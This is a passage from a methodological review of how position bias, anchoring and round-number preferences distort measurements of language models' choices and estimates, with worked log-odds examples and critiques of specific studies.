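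Larger models can have the same problem. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum in 100% of prompts that listed it second and 23% of those that listed it first. The shares for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 94% and 17%. Sonnet also shows a modest preference for the later sum, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of position when they attribute both models' mid-range averages entirely to it. If Sonnet's pooled shares are treated as probabilities, the log-odds of choosing the later sum are 2.75 when it is listed second and −1.59 when it is listed first. Half the difference, about 2.2, is the effect of position, and the mean, about 0.6, is the preference for the later sum. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum at least 92% of the time in both orders.

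Some newer models still show this effect. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the options changed the winner in nearly half of the decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, but had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B.

The order of the options matters most when a model is unsure. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured certainty separately from order by presenting each option alone. The less certain a model was, the more often shuffling the options changed its answer, mostly switching between options it ranked near the top. An experiment that varies an amount until the choice reverses brings the model into this uncertain state by design.

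Averaging over both orders removes the overall lean towards one position. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent picked the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products' other cues gave little basis for choosing. The study estimates how large a price difference a sales cue is worth by averaging the choice curves for the two positions and finding where the average crosses one half. But it notes that this point generally differs from the mean of the points where the two curves cross one half separately.

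The mean of the two switch points and the amount at which the averaged curve crosses one half can be far apart. Suppose that in one order a model switches at €6 and its log-odds of accepting rise by 2 per euro, while in the other it switches at €14 and they rise by 0.5 per euro. The mean of the switch points is €10, but the averaged curve crosses one half at €7.60. At €7.60 the log-odds are +3.2 in the first order and −3.2 in the second, so the model accepts 96% of the time in the first and 4% in the second, and isn't indifferent in either.

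A position bias can even be mistaken for a neutral preference. Tak and colleagues offered models a bet on an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls, or on an urn with an unknown mixture. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. Olmo3-7B's instruction-tuned version seemed neutral, but it was largely following the order of the options, which the researchers had randomized.

### Grids, repeated samples and both orders

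The remedy is to test a full grid of amounts instead of searching, sample each amount repeatedly with the options in both orders, and read the log-odds when they are available. Tak and colleagues used a grid to test whether preferences change continuously. They told the model to maximize its money and offered it a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with some probability and $10 otherwise. They varied that probability from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent chooser should switch only once, at around 50%, and they lowered a model's score for every pattern with more than one switch. A binary search would have skipped most of these prompts and missed the extra switches.

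The grid still leaves gaps between its points, and repeated sampling takes many more queries than the search. For the $47 item, 20 amounts with 50 samples each in both orders would take 2,000 queries, compared with about ten for the search. Buchanan and Foster estimate the preferences of models with hidden logits from repeated choices, using the same statistical methods that economists use for people. With an open-weight model and one-word answers, 40 runs would give the log-odds for the whole grid. If the model writes out its reasoning, the experimenter has to sample many versions of that reasoning, even with an open-weight model.

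If the model chose "later" 10% of the time at $300, $600 and $925, the boundary would be false. If the share rose slowly from $600 and reached one half near $925, the switch point would be real, but the search would have made it look abrupt. Only a jump between $924 and $925 that persisted after resampling and changing the order would need an explanation specific to $925.

Answers can agree across orders for reasons other than a stable preference. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes earlier work on 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, where averaging each order with its reverse reduced the number of changed answers, partly because the models settled on the same wrong option. Experimenters should therefore report the two orders separately as well as their average. They can also avoid forcing a model without a preference to pick a side. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "Equal" and "Depends"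 as possible answers to a set of moral dilemmas and reported how often models used them.

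## Anchoring: numbers in the prompt that move answers and choices

Testing every amount in both orders does not control for the other numbers in a prompt, such as the length of the wait, the ends of a rating scale or a price mentioned in passing. If one of them acts as an anchor, it moves the switch point even though the offer stays the same. Psychologists had studied anchoring in people for decades before anyone looked for it in language models.

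### Anchoring in people

In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or at 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

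In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman turned this two-step procedure, a comparison followed by an estimate, into a standard measurement. Their anchoring index divides the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the anchors:

A = (M_high − M_low) / (H − L),

where H and L are the high and low anchors, and M_high and M_low are the median estimates that follow them. For the wheel of fortune, A is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means that the estimates ignore the anchors, and an index of 1 means that they move as far apart as the anchors do. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual range for people at about 0.4 to 0.6.

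Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that seeing an irrelevant number can shift a person's later estimate, even when no one asks them to compare the two. Such incidental anchors are the more likely problem in experiments on choice, where the prompt seldom asks the model to compare anything with an irrelevant number.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that comparing a quantity with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and that people then base their estimate on those facts. This explanation suits the two-step procedure better than it suits Wilson's experiments, in which nobody has to make a comparison.

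Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec extended anchoring to prices in 2003. Their participants wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy a product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Participants with higher digits offered more. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth with the highest digits offered over three times as much as the fifth with the lowest. Of all the human results, this one is the closest to a moved switch point, because the most somebody will pay is the amount at which their choice reverses.

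### When following the number is reasonable

A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, but a colleague's guess does, and a sensible person takes it into account. Suppose an estimator's own best guess is m, with an error variance of s², and a colleague's guess is g, with an error variance of r². If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best combined estimate is

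m + w(g − m), where w = s² / (s² + r²).

If an experimenter varies the colleague's guess and calculates the anchoring index, the result will be exactly w. When the colleague is as well informed as the estimator, w is 0.5, which is in the middle of the range psychologists report for anchored people. For a random number, r² is infinite, so w should be 0. An index of 0.5 is therefore a clear bias when the anchor is random, but good practice when it is an equally reliable second opinion.

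The two-step procedure falls somewhere in between. A listener asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords may reasonably assume that 2,500 is not an absurd number. Participants can't reasonably assume this when the number comes from a wheel, because they know its source.

*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing language models for five cognitive biases, uses a prompt that shows how hard the distinction can be. The model has to estimate how many jellybeans are in a hidden jar, is told "Your friend guesses 750", and chooses from 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. It picks 800, the option closest to the friend's guess.

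Shaikh and colleagues then calculated a Shapley value for each word in the prompt. This is the average change in an answer's probability when the word is added, taken over all combinations of the other words. For the answer 800, the number 750 had the second-highest value, after the option itself. They take this as evidence of anchoring.

The model's choice of 800 is evidence that the friend's guess matters, but a person who couldn't see the jar should also pick 800, because the guess is the only information about the jar in the prompt apart from the four options. Shaikh and colleagues also don't describe a version without the friend, so the model might have chosen 800 anyway. A better test would replace the friend with a slot machine and compare a result of 750 with a result of 220. If the answer moved from 800 to 200, the model would be following a number it had no reason to use.

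Shaikh and colleagues' other test asks how many times the letter r occurs in "barrier". The models they tested wrongly answered 2. When the prompt added that a friend insists on 4, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o gave the correct answer, 3. Anchoring predicts this move towards 4, but the researchers also suggest that the friend's claim prompts the model to reconsider the count. Repeating the test with a friend who insists on 1 would help distinguish these explanations, since anchoring would then pull the answer down.

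### Early experiments with estimates

Most of the anchors in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) also carry information. The 62 questions come from a game in which people predict outcomes such as next Tuesday's Tesla share price. Every prompt included a first hint, for instance that the price had been $334.34 the previous Tuesday. One treatment added that day's low, $326.00, and another added its high, $343.55. For other questions, the added hints were named players' predictions. Lou and Sun asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo each question 30 times at a temperature of 0.8.

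The higher hint produced the lower answer in only 11 of 162 cases. In the first question, the hints were 600 apart, and the mean answers differed by 123 for GPT-4, 317 for GPT-4o and 399 for GPT-3.5, giving indices of 0.21, 0.53 and 0.66. These three models are now out of date. The consistent direction shows that the models use the hints, but it doesn't establish a bias, because a forecaster who learns yesterday's high instead of yesterday's low has some reason to forecast a higher price.

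Running each question 30 times provides less evidence than it seems to. In 78 of 108 cases with only the first hint in the prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number in every run. A tiny p-value from such runs shows that the answer to this one wording is repeatable, but not that a different wording would produce the same shift.

Huang and colleagues used new questions to reduce the chance that models had memorized the answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated candidates, and people selected and checked them. Sixty questions use the two-step procedure. Another forty open with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before asking for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. The researchers ran eleven models, usually 100 times per question in each condition, but ran Qwen3-235B-A22B only 30 times on the two-step questions to save money. They counted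 a two-step question as anchored if the difference between the high and low conditions was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Mean index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
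| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

The larger models are less anchored, and the two reasoning models have the lowest overall shares. Irrelevant numbers affect the stronger models much less than comparison questions do, as we would expect if those models use the number in a comparison as a hint. Five of the eleven models have an index below the human range.

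However, the measure for irrelevant numbers can exceed the threshold of 0.2 that Huang and colleagues set even when there is no anchoring. It averages the absolute relative difference between answers with and without the slot machine over 100 pairs. A model that outputs 8 kg half the time and 12 kg half the time, whatever the slot machine shows, would average 0.21. Huang and colleagues also require a statistically significant difference, which excludes most cases of random variation. But an answer that moved away from the anchor would still count as anchored, and so would a reversed effect in the two-step questions, because they take the absolute value of the index there too.

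In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) avoided sampling noise by reading the model's probabilities directly. The prompt contained the result of a spinner or similar device, a question about whether a certain share of the countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and a request to estimate the share. Valencia-Clavijo then calculated the probability of each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled these 101 probabilities to sum to one, and took the expected value, Σ i·p(i).

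With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the human experiment. Dividing by the 55 points between the anchors gives indices of about 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for humans. The models, which include GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, are small and old, and Valencia-Clavijo warns against a direct comparison because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from five. Still, the shift was upwards in most cases, and it persisted with other anchor pairs, such as 15 and 70.

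### Knowledge, confidence and newer models

When a model can already answer correctly, an anchor adds no useful information. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about real quantities and about invented commodities with no true value. The anchoring index was exactly zero for the known facts and close to complete for the invented quantities. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring study made no difference, whereas in the same experiments it conformed to a unanimous wrong majority only when the prompt named the conformity experiment. Bose notes that the anchoring result is equally consistent with rational use of the only available signal. The model has no information about the price of an invented commodity, so s² in the formula above is very large and w is close to 1 for almost any guess with a finite error.

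Current models are also hard to test for anchoring because they already know many of the answers. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) took 36 of the two-step questions by Huang and colleagues, added 24 new ones and set aside ten of the 60 to screen the models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the true values, so Jhang withdrew the significance tests for anchoring planned for those two models. Questions chosen in 2025 because models didn't know the answers are of little use for testing these models.

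Jhang's design separates bias from good sense better than its predecessors do. Each question had a high anchor of 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor of the true value divided by 1.5. In one version the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other to a "reliable reference source". The index uses logarithms, so that questions about tens and questions about millions count equally:

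A = [ln(estimate_high) − ln(estimate_low)] / [ln(H) − ln(L)].

Since H is 2.25 times L, the estimate after a high anchor is typically 2.25^A times the estimate after a low one. With random anchors, Qwen3-8B's index A was about 0.946, so its estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high anchor. For gpt-oss-120B, the index was 0.039, so its estimates were about 3% higher. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. The tests Jhang planned in advance for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120B found no significant effect of random anchors, though Jhang notes that this doesn't prove there is none.

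A model's confidence may affect anchoring more than its knowledge does. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama and Qwen models (a distilled model learns from another model's outputs). The more confident a model was, the less an irrelevant number moved its answer, and confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as correct ones did. The strength of this relationship depended on how the model was trained after pretraining.

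Part of this pattern could be arithmetic, since the same change in log-odds moves a probability of 99% much less than one of 50%. A confident model's probabilities can therefore look resistant to an anchor even when the anchor shifts its logits as much as it would a less confident model's. This distinction hardly matters in choice experiments near a switch point, where the model is by definition close to an even choice.

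Recent models still show some anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared six biases in seven models released in 2025 or later, with ten responses per condition at temperature 1. Anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans, while four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model. The paper used only five items per bias, which is too few to estimate the effect's general size.

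A study's conclusion about anchoring can also depend on design choices that seem minor. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrated this by crossing nine models with five questions, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, two rules for outliers and three ways of delivering the anchor (a comparison question, a number embedded in the task, or an incidental mention). Most readers would regard the resulting 2,430 specifications as the same experiment, but a researcher who ran only one could report a conclusion that other specifications would contradict. A single index of "anchoring in language models" is therefore of little use without the question, the model and the source of the number.

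### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to look for anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ten questions where the model had been anchored, they restored saved activations at particular tokens and layers, in both the attention components and the multilayer perceptrons. Restoring the attention activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer, but only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. The tokens naming the question's subject mattered about as much. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mostly while the model is still combining neighbouring tokens into meanings.

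The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Once attention has copied the anchor's value to the end of the prompt, changing the vector at the anchor's position can no longer affect the answer, even if the model forms its estimate in a much later layer. The early peak therefore shows when the information leaves the anchor's position, and perhaps nothing more. The researchers also averaged the results for most other tokens, which could hide a strong effect at a single late position.

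Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's influence from outside, by leaving out parts of the prompt. The prompt has four fields: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor. For each possible answer, the study calculates how much the anchor adds to the log-probability of that answer, averaged over the eight combinations of the other three fields:

β = (1/8) Σ [v(S with anchor) − v(S)],

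where S is a combination of the other fields and v is the log-probability of the answer given that prompt. This average is known as a Banzhaf value. It needs only 16 versions of each prompt, so the calculation is exact.

The attributions often disagreed with the behaviour. For GPT-Neo-125M, replacing the low anchor with the high one usually raised the estimate but lowered the anchor's average contribution. This can happen because the study averages β over all 101 answers with equal weight. An anchor of 65 can make 60% much more likely relative to 10% while making the 101 answers less likely on average. Removing the anchor also leaves a broken sentence such as "The spinner stopped at.", so some of the measured contribution may come from the anchor making the sentence grammatical. The method shows that the anchor field influences the probabilities, but it doesn't locate any step inside the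 model.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used the most careful controls. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one question, the true answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. Each prompt opens with a sentence about a slot machine that contains one of the anchors. The control prompt replaces that number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens, so the two prompts differ only in the number.

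Their measure, m, is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the anchor. A drop in m is a shift in log-odds towards the anchor. The table gives its average for four models, and the shift in the expected answer as a fraction of the range of options.

| Model | Change in m, low / high anchor | Shift in expected answer, low / high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 / −0.31 | −0.035 / +0.042 |
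| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78 / −1.41 | −0.063 / +0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28 / −2.29 | −0.112 / +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.69 / −7.10 | −0.141 / +0.202 |

The base models already show the effect, so instruction tuning can't be its only source. In Qwen, high anchors change m three times as much after instruction tuning, but they shift the expected answer only about one and a half times as far. The log-odds can evidently change a lot without a matching change in the answers, which fits the fact that when a model is already confident, even a large change in log-odds has little effect on its probabilities.

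Owusu and colleagues then searched for the connections between components that carry this change. They ranked the connections by their estimated contribution to m. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections at their values from the control prompt, replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the difference in m this recovered. They summarized the results with a score that equals 1 if even the smallest sets recover the full difference. The best ranking of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while rankings of whole components scored at most 0.71. The anchor thus seems to act through particular connections, and there is no single biased component to remove.

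Low and high anchors share most of these routes. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors are also in the top 5% for high anchors, and the connections found with one kind of anchor recover the other's effect almost as well. The routes transfer less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors in the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of the model's own connections recovered 92% of the difference, but the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

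Both patching studies found the effect in the earlier layers of Llama, but Owusu and colleagues found it in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so anchoring isn't always confined to early layers. Neither study shows what the routes do with the number. In the multiple-choice task, the number on the slot machine is identical to one of the options, so a route that merely matches repeated text would lower m just as a route that compares magnitudes would. It would also shift the expected answer, because the anchors lie at the ends of the range. Using an anchor of 47 in a question that offers 49 but not 47 would distinguish the two kinds of route, since there would be no identical text to match.

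### Attempts to remove the effect

Lou and Sun tried asking the model to reason step by step, to think of general principles first, to ignore the hint, and to reflect on its answer. They judged none of these sufficient, and recommend giving the model hints from several sides so that no single one dominates. This is sound advice for any forecaster when the hints carry information, because it supplies better evidence, but it doesn't make the model less susceptible to an irrelevant number.

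Huang and colleagues tested seven methods of reducing anchoring on two small models. In the most successful method, the model sets a standard for its own thinking before it answers. This reduced the share of anchored questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 34.7% to 24.7%. The whole reduction came from the two-step questions, where the share fell by half, while the share for irrelevant numbers rose slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the overall share hardly changed, from 40.0% to 40.8%, and the share for irrelevant numbers rose from 35% to 50%. Supplying helpful background knowledge raised Llama's overall share to 50.5%. Retraining on unanchored conversations lowered the shares by only one to three points.

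Reasoning thus looks like the best remedy so far, mainly because the two reasoning models have the lowest shares of the eleven models compared. But they are also among the largest, and the comparison doesn't include the same model with and without reasoning. Huang and colleagues add that DeepSeek-R1 mentions the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where the effect is mild. They suggest that other considerations weaken the anchor's effect, though a model would also be less likely to mention the anchor if it could answer the question without it.

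Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them. The anchoring index for random anchors fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120B. The method can apparently reduce anchoring in a strongly anchored model but increase it in one that was barely affected.

### Prices and negotiations

In a negotiation, the first offer can anchor everything that follows. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) had models from the GPT and Gemini families bargain over a camera that the seller first offered at $550 or $520. The higher opening price generally led to a higher final price. Some weaker bargainers also changed their offers in the wrong direction. As the buyer, GPT-4o mini offered one price and then a lower one, which people seldom do.

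*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining over supply contracts, including negotiations in which Gemini 3 Pro played both sides. In 1,080 negotiations that the buyer opened, the opening offer correlated strongly with the final payment and moderately with the final quantity. Both correlations were much weaker in another 1,080 that the seller opened. These correlations may not be evidence of anchoring, because the models chose their own opening offers. Buyers with different private information opened with different offers, and that information could also have shaped the final contract, producing the same pattern even if the opening number had no effect.

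Even a planted opening price can give a buyer who knows nothing else a reason to expect to pay more, because a seller who asks for $550 may have a higher minimum than one who asks for $520. Takenami and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, wrote a prompt that removes some of this reason. It warns the buyer that the seller will open above the real target price to anchor the negotiation, and advises the buyer to keep to the original budget, make a low counter-offer or ask for reasons. According to Jhang's summary of the paper, reasoning models were less anchored in these price negotiations.

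The experiment by Ariely and colleagues would avoid the problem, because nobody thinks a social security number is evidence of a keyboard's value. No one seems to have published a close equivalent for language models, in which a plainly random number comes before a question about the most the model would pay. The closest evidence on willingness to pay therefore comes from bargaining, where the anchors are informative.

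### How an anchor would move a switch point

Anchoring studies measure estimates, whereas a cost experiment records choices. Suppose a model's log-odds of accepting a fee of x dollars are 4 − 0.2x. Its switch point, where it is equally likely to accept or refuse, is $20. If a number elsewhere in the prompt adds 1 to the log-odds, they become 5 − 0.2x and the switch point moves to $25. At a fee of $22, the log-odds rise from −0.4 to 0.6, which raises the probability of accepting from 40% to 65%. The majority answer at $22 therefore flips from refusing to accepting, although the fee and the service are unchanged.

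The anchoring index can predict such a shift if the model compares the fee with its estimate of a fair price. In the example, the log-odds equal 0.2(V − x), where x is the fee and V is the estimated fair price, $20. Replacing a low anchor L with a high anchor H raises both V and the switch point by A(H − L), where A is the anchoring index. With an index of 0.25 and anchors of $15 and $35, the shift is $5, which corresponds to the change of 1 in the log-odds.

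An anchor could also make the model less sensitive to the fee. Log-odds of 4 − 0.16x also cross zero at $25, but the acceptance rates differ at other fees. At $40, the original model accepts 1.8% of the time. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises this to 4.7%, while the flatter slope raises it to 8.3%. An experimenter who measures only the switch point can't tell these two cases apart.

A higher acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the model was anchored, since the added sentence may just make it more likely to say Yes. Testing a refund as well as a fee would help distinguish the two effects, because both raise the switch point for a fee but they move the switch point for a refund in opposite directions. Suppose the log-odds of accepting a refund of x dollars are 0.2x − 4, which again gives a switch point of $20. A high anchor should make refunds look small, and if it lowers the log-odds by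 1, the switch point rises to $25. If the model instead becomes more likely to say Yes in general, and this raises the log-odds by 1, the switch point falls to $15.

A result from Owusu and colleagues is a reason for caution. They varied the number of options in their multiple-choice questions and counted the questions on which low anchors lowered the expected answer and high anchors raised it.

| Model | Two options | Five options | Nine options |
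|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 76% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38% | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 40% | 66% |

With two options, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was reversed, and a high anchor lowered the expected answer by 42% of the range. Two options that span the range are presumably just the two anchor values, and the model may avoid the one that repeats the irrelevant number. Yes and No contain no number to avoid, so the reversal may not carry over to a choice between them. But most cost experiments offer two answers, and we can't safely assume from the nine-option results that an anchor moves a two-way choice in the expected direction or by a similar amount.

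### Anchors hidden in cost experiments

No study appears to have measured how far an anchor moves the switch point of a language model's choices. The experiments on pain, shutdown and waiting contain several numbers that could move it, but generally kept them fixed, so the published results can't show whether the numbers had any effect.

The ends of a scale are the most obvious candidates for anchors. Keeling and colleagues told models that pain ran up to 10, and Mikaelson and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reversal at the midpoint of the deletion scale would be less puzzling if it moved to 10 on a scale from 0 to 20. In a small pilot by Jhang, the endpoint changed how much irrelevant anchors affected estimates. GPT-4o mini's answers differed by 3.27 percentage points between high and low anchors on a scale up to 100, but by only 0.87 points on a scale up to 13,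 after conversion to percentages. Each figure is based on four problems, and the pilot measured estimates of a mixture, not choices.

Numbers within the offer itself could also act as anchors. In the waiting experiment by Cedro and colleagues, "60 minutes" appears next to a refund in euros. The wait should affect the choice, but the numeral 60 could also affect it separately. Writing "one hour" instead would remove the numeral and keep the wait the same. Instructions may also contain a sample answer or price, and an example of €5 might move the switch point towards €5.

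Earlier trials can act as anchors when the experimenter asks about several amounts in one conversation. Valencia-Clavijo cites work in which a model's earlier ratings influenced its later ones, and other work in which previous relevance scores shifted a model's judgment of the next document. A series of refunds that starts at €0.10 might therefore produce a lower switch point than one that starts at €1,000. Sending each amount in a separate conversation removes this anchor, but the scale, the examples and the other numbers in the offer remain as possible anchors.

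## Round numbers: preferred, avoided, and as points where choices jump

An amount may stand out because it is round, even when nothing else in the prompt acts as an anchor. Studies of language models usually count multiples of 5 or 10 as round. Models produce these numbers far more often than chance when they give percentages or grades, and far less often than chance when asked for a random number. There is weaker evidence that a round amount in the prompt changes what a model chooses.

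A model's tendency to write certain numbers may not appear in its choice curve, because there it reads the amounts instead of writing them. The tendency matters if the model writes down a limit before choosing, such as the most it would pay, and then sticks to it.

### Percentages and grades

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four GPT models to act as financial advisers to 1,000 invented clients. For each client, the model chose from 20 products, such as index funds and Treasury bonds, and gave each chosen product a percentage of the portfolio. The percentages had to add up to 100, but the prompt didn't ask for round ones. Depending on the model, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5.

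Ross and Lo measure the excess with the index

b = (p − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20),

where p is the observed share of multiples of 5, and 0.20 is the share they would expect if all whole percentages were equally likely. An index of 0 means no excess, and 1 means that every percentage is a multiple of 5. If p is 0.89, b is 0.69/0.80, or about 0.86. The lowest published value is 0.87, and the small difference comes from rounding p. GPT-4o had the highest, 1.00.

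When the models had to search the web first, the index fell from 0.87–0.96 to 0.54–0.61 for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 0.95 for GPT-4o. Ross and Lo had to require the search because the model searched for fewer than 1% of clients when they only offered or encouraged it. It isn't clear why searching reduces rounding. The models spread the money more widely after a search, and small holdings are harder to keep at multiples of 5, but GPT-4o's spread increased the most and its rounding hardly changed.

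The index also overstates the number of separate decisions to round. If all but one of a client's percentages are multiples of 5, the last must be one too, because the total is 100. Rounding is also not necessarily a mistake, since an adviser who can't justify 17% over 15% has good reason to write 15%. Ross and Lo call the pattern "round-number anchoring", but it is not anchoring in the usual sense, because no number in the prompt pulls the answers towards it.

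Rounding an answer can still produce an abrupt flip, even at an amount that is not round. Suppose the percentage a model would recommend holding in shares rises by 0.1 points with every $1,000 of income, and the model rounds it to the nearest multiple of 5. Its advice then stays at 60% across a $50,000 range of incomes and jumps to 65% when the unrounded figure passes 62.5%, which could happen at an income of $83,400 or any other amount.

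Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern in grading. A model gave 1,000 student essays grades from 1 to 100 and strongly favoured multiples of 5. The most common grade in all their grading experiments was 65, which roundness alone can't explain, because 60 and 70 are rounder. If a school admitted every applicant with at least 65, raising the pass mark to 66 would exclude a large group at once, even though their essays might be no worse than those just above the new mark.

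The text that models learn from may explain part of this. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) found that numbers ending in 5 are more common than those ending in 7 in an open collection of three trillion tokens. Such frequencies can affect answers even when they should be irrelevant. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open-weight models on numerical tasks whose correct answers used every digit equally often, but the models wrote small digits too often, in a pattern close to the one in pretraining text.

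### Requests for a random number

If frequency in text were the whole explanation, models should also favour round numbers when nothing else guides their answer. Ansari (2026) tested this in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* by asking models for a random integer between 1 and N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Ansari computed each integer's probability from its token probabilities, so the results contain no sampling error. The study covers 18 lines of open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 15 of these lines, both the base and the instruction-tuned version gave usable answers.

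To measure avoidance, Ansari divides the probability a model gives to a set of numbers by the probability a uniform choice would give it. Excluding 100 itself, there are nine multiples of 10 between 1 and 100, so their uniform share is 9%. The median ratio for base models is 0.92, so these nine numbers receive about 8.3%. For tuned models the median ratio rounds to 0.00, so the nine numbers receive less than 0.05% in total. The table gives the median ratios, excluding the endpoints 1 and N.

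| Numbers | Models | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10 | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 5 but not of 10 | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Multiples of 5 but not of 10 | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The last column is the most informative, since 10 is the only multiple of 10 strictly between 1 and 20. Frequency in text can't by itself explain even the base models' choices, because they choose multiples of 10 no more often than they would if every number were equally likely. Base models also received a different prompt, with two worked examples whose answers were 4 and 9, but those examples are unlikely to explain why base models write more round numbers than tuned ones.

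Part of the avoidance arises because instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer numbers. It made the distribution less uniform in all 15 pairs, and in some cases one number received nearly all the probability. In the range up to 30, the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of practically 1, which left almost none for any other number, round or not. Ansari removes each model's favourite before comparing odd and even numbers, but doesn't do the same for the round-number comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The favourites themselves also move away from round numbers, though. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite was 50 among base models and 42 among tuned ones.

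The exact wording of the prompt also matters, and Ansari used only one main prompt. Tuned Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 98% in the range up to 30, but only 60% in the prompt where Huang and Liu later changed the model's answer from 17 to 15 by editing a neuron.

Ansari also ran some models on two machines that store numbers in different formats. Under greedy decoding, the two machines gave the same answer in 117 of 125 cases. Most disagreements at low temperatures arose where the top two candidates were so nearly tied that tiny arithmetic errors changed which one was chosen. A greedy answer near a switch point can therefore flip even when the prompt and the model stay the same.

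### Do estimates and random numbers call for opposite habits?

People often use a round number to show that an estimate is rough. A round number makes a poor "random" answer, though, because it looks chosen. If models learned both conventions from people, they would round their estimates and avoid round numbers when asked for a random number.

Research on people supports part of this. Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across their study and earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, and suggested that they rule out the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3. That list doesn't include round numbers, and Ansari found that tuned models hardly avoid midpoints. Extending the idea to round numbers is reasonable, but these studies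 of people didn't test it.

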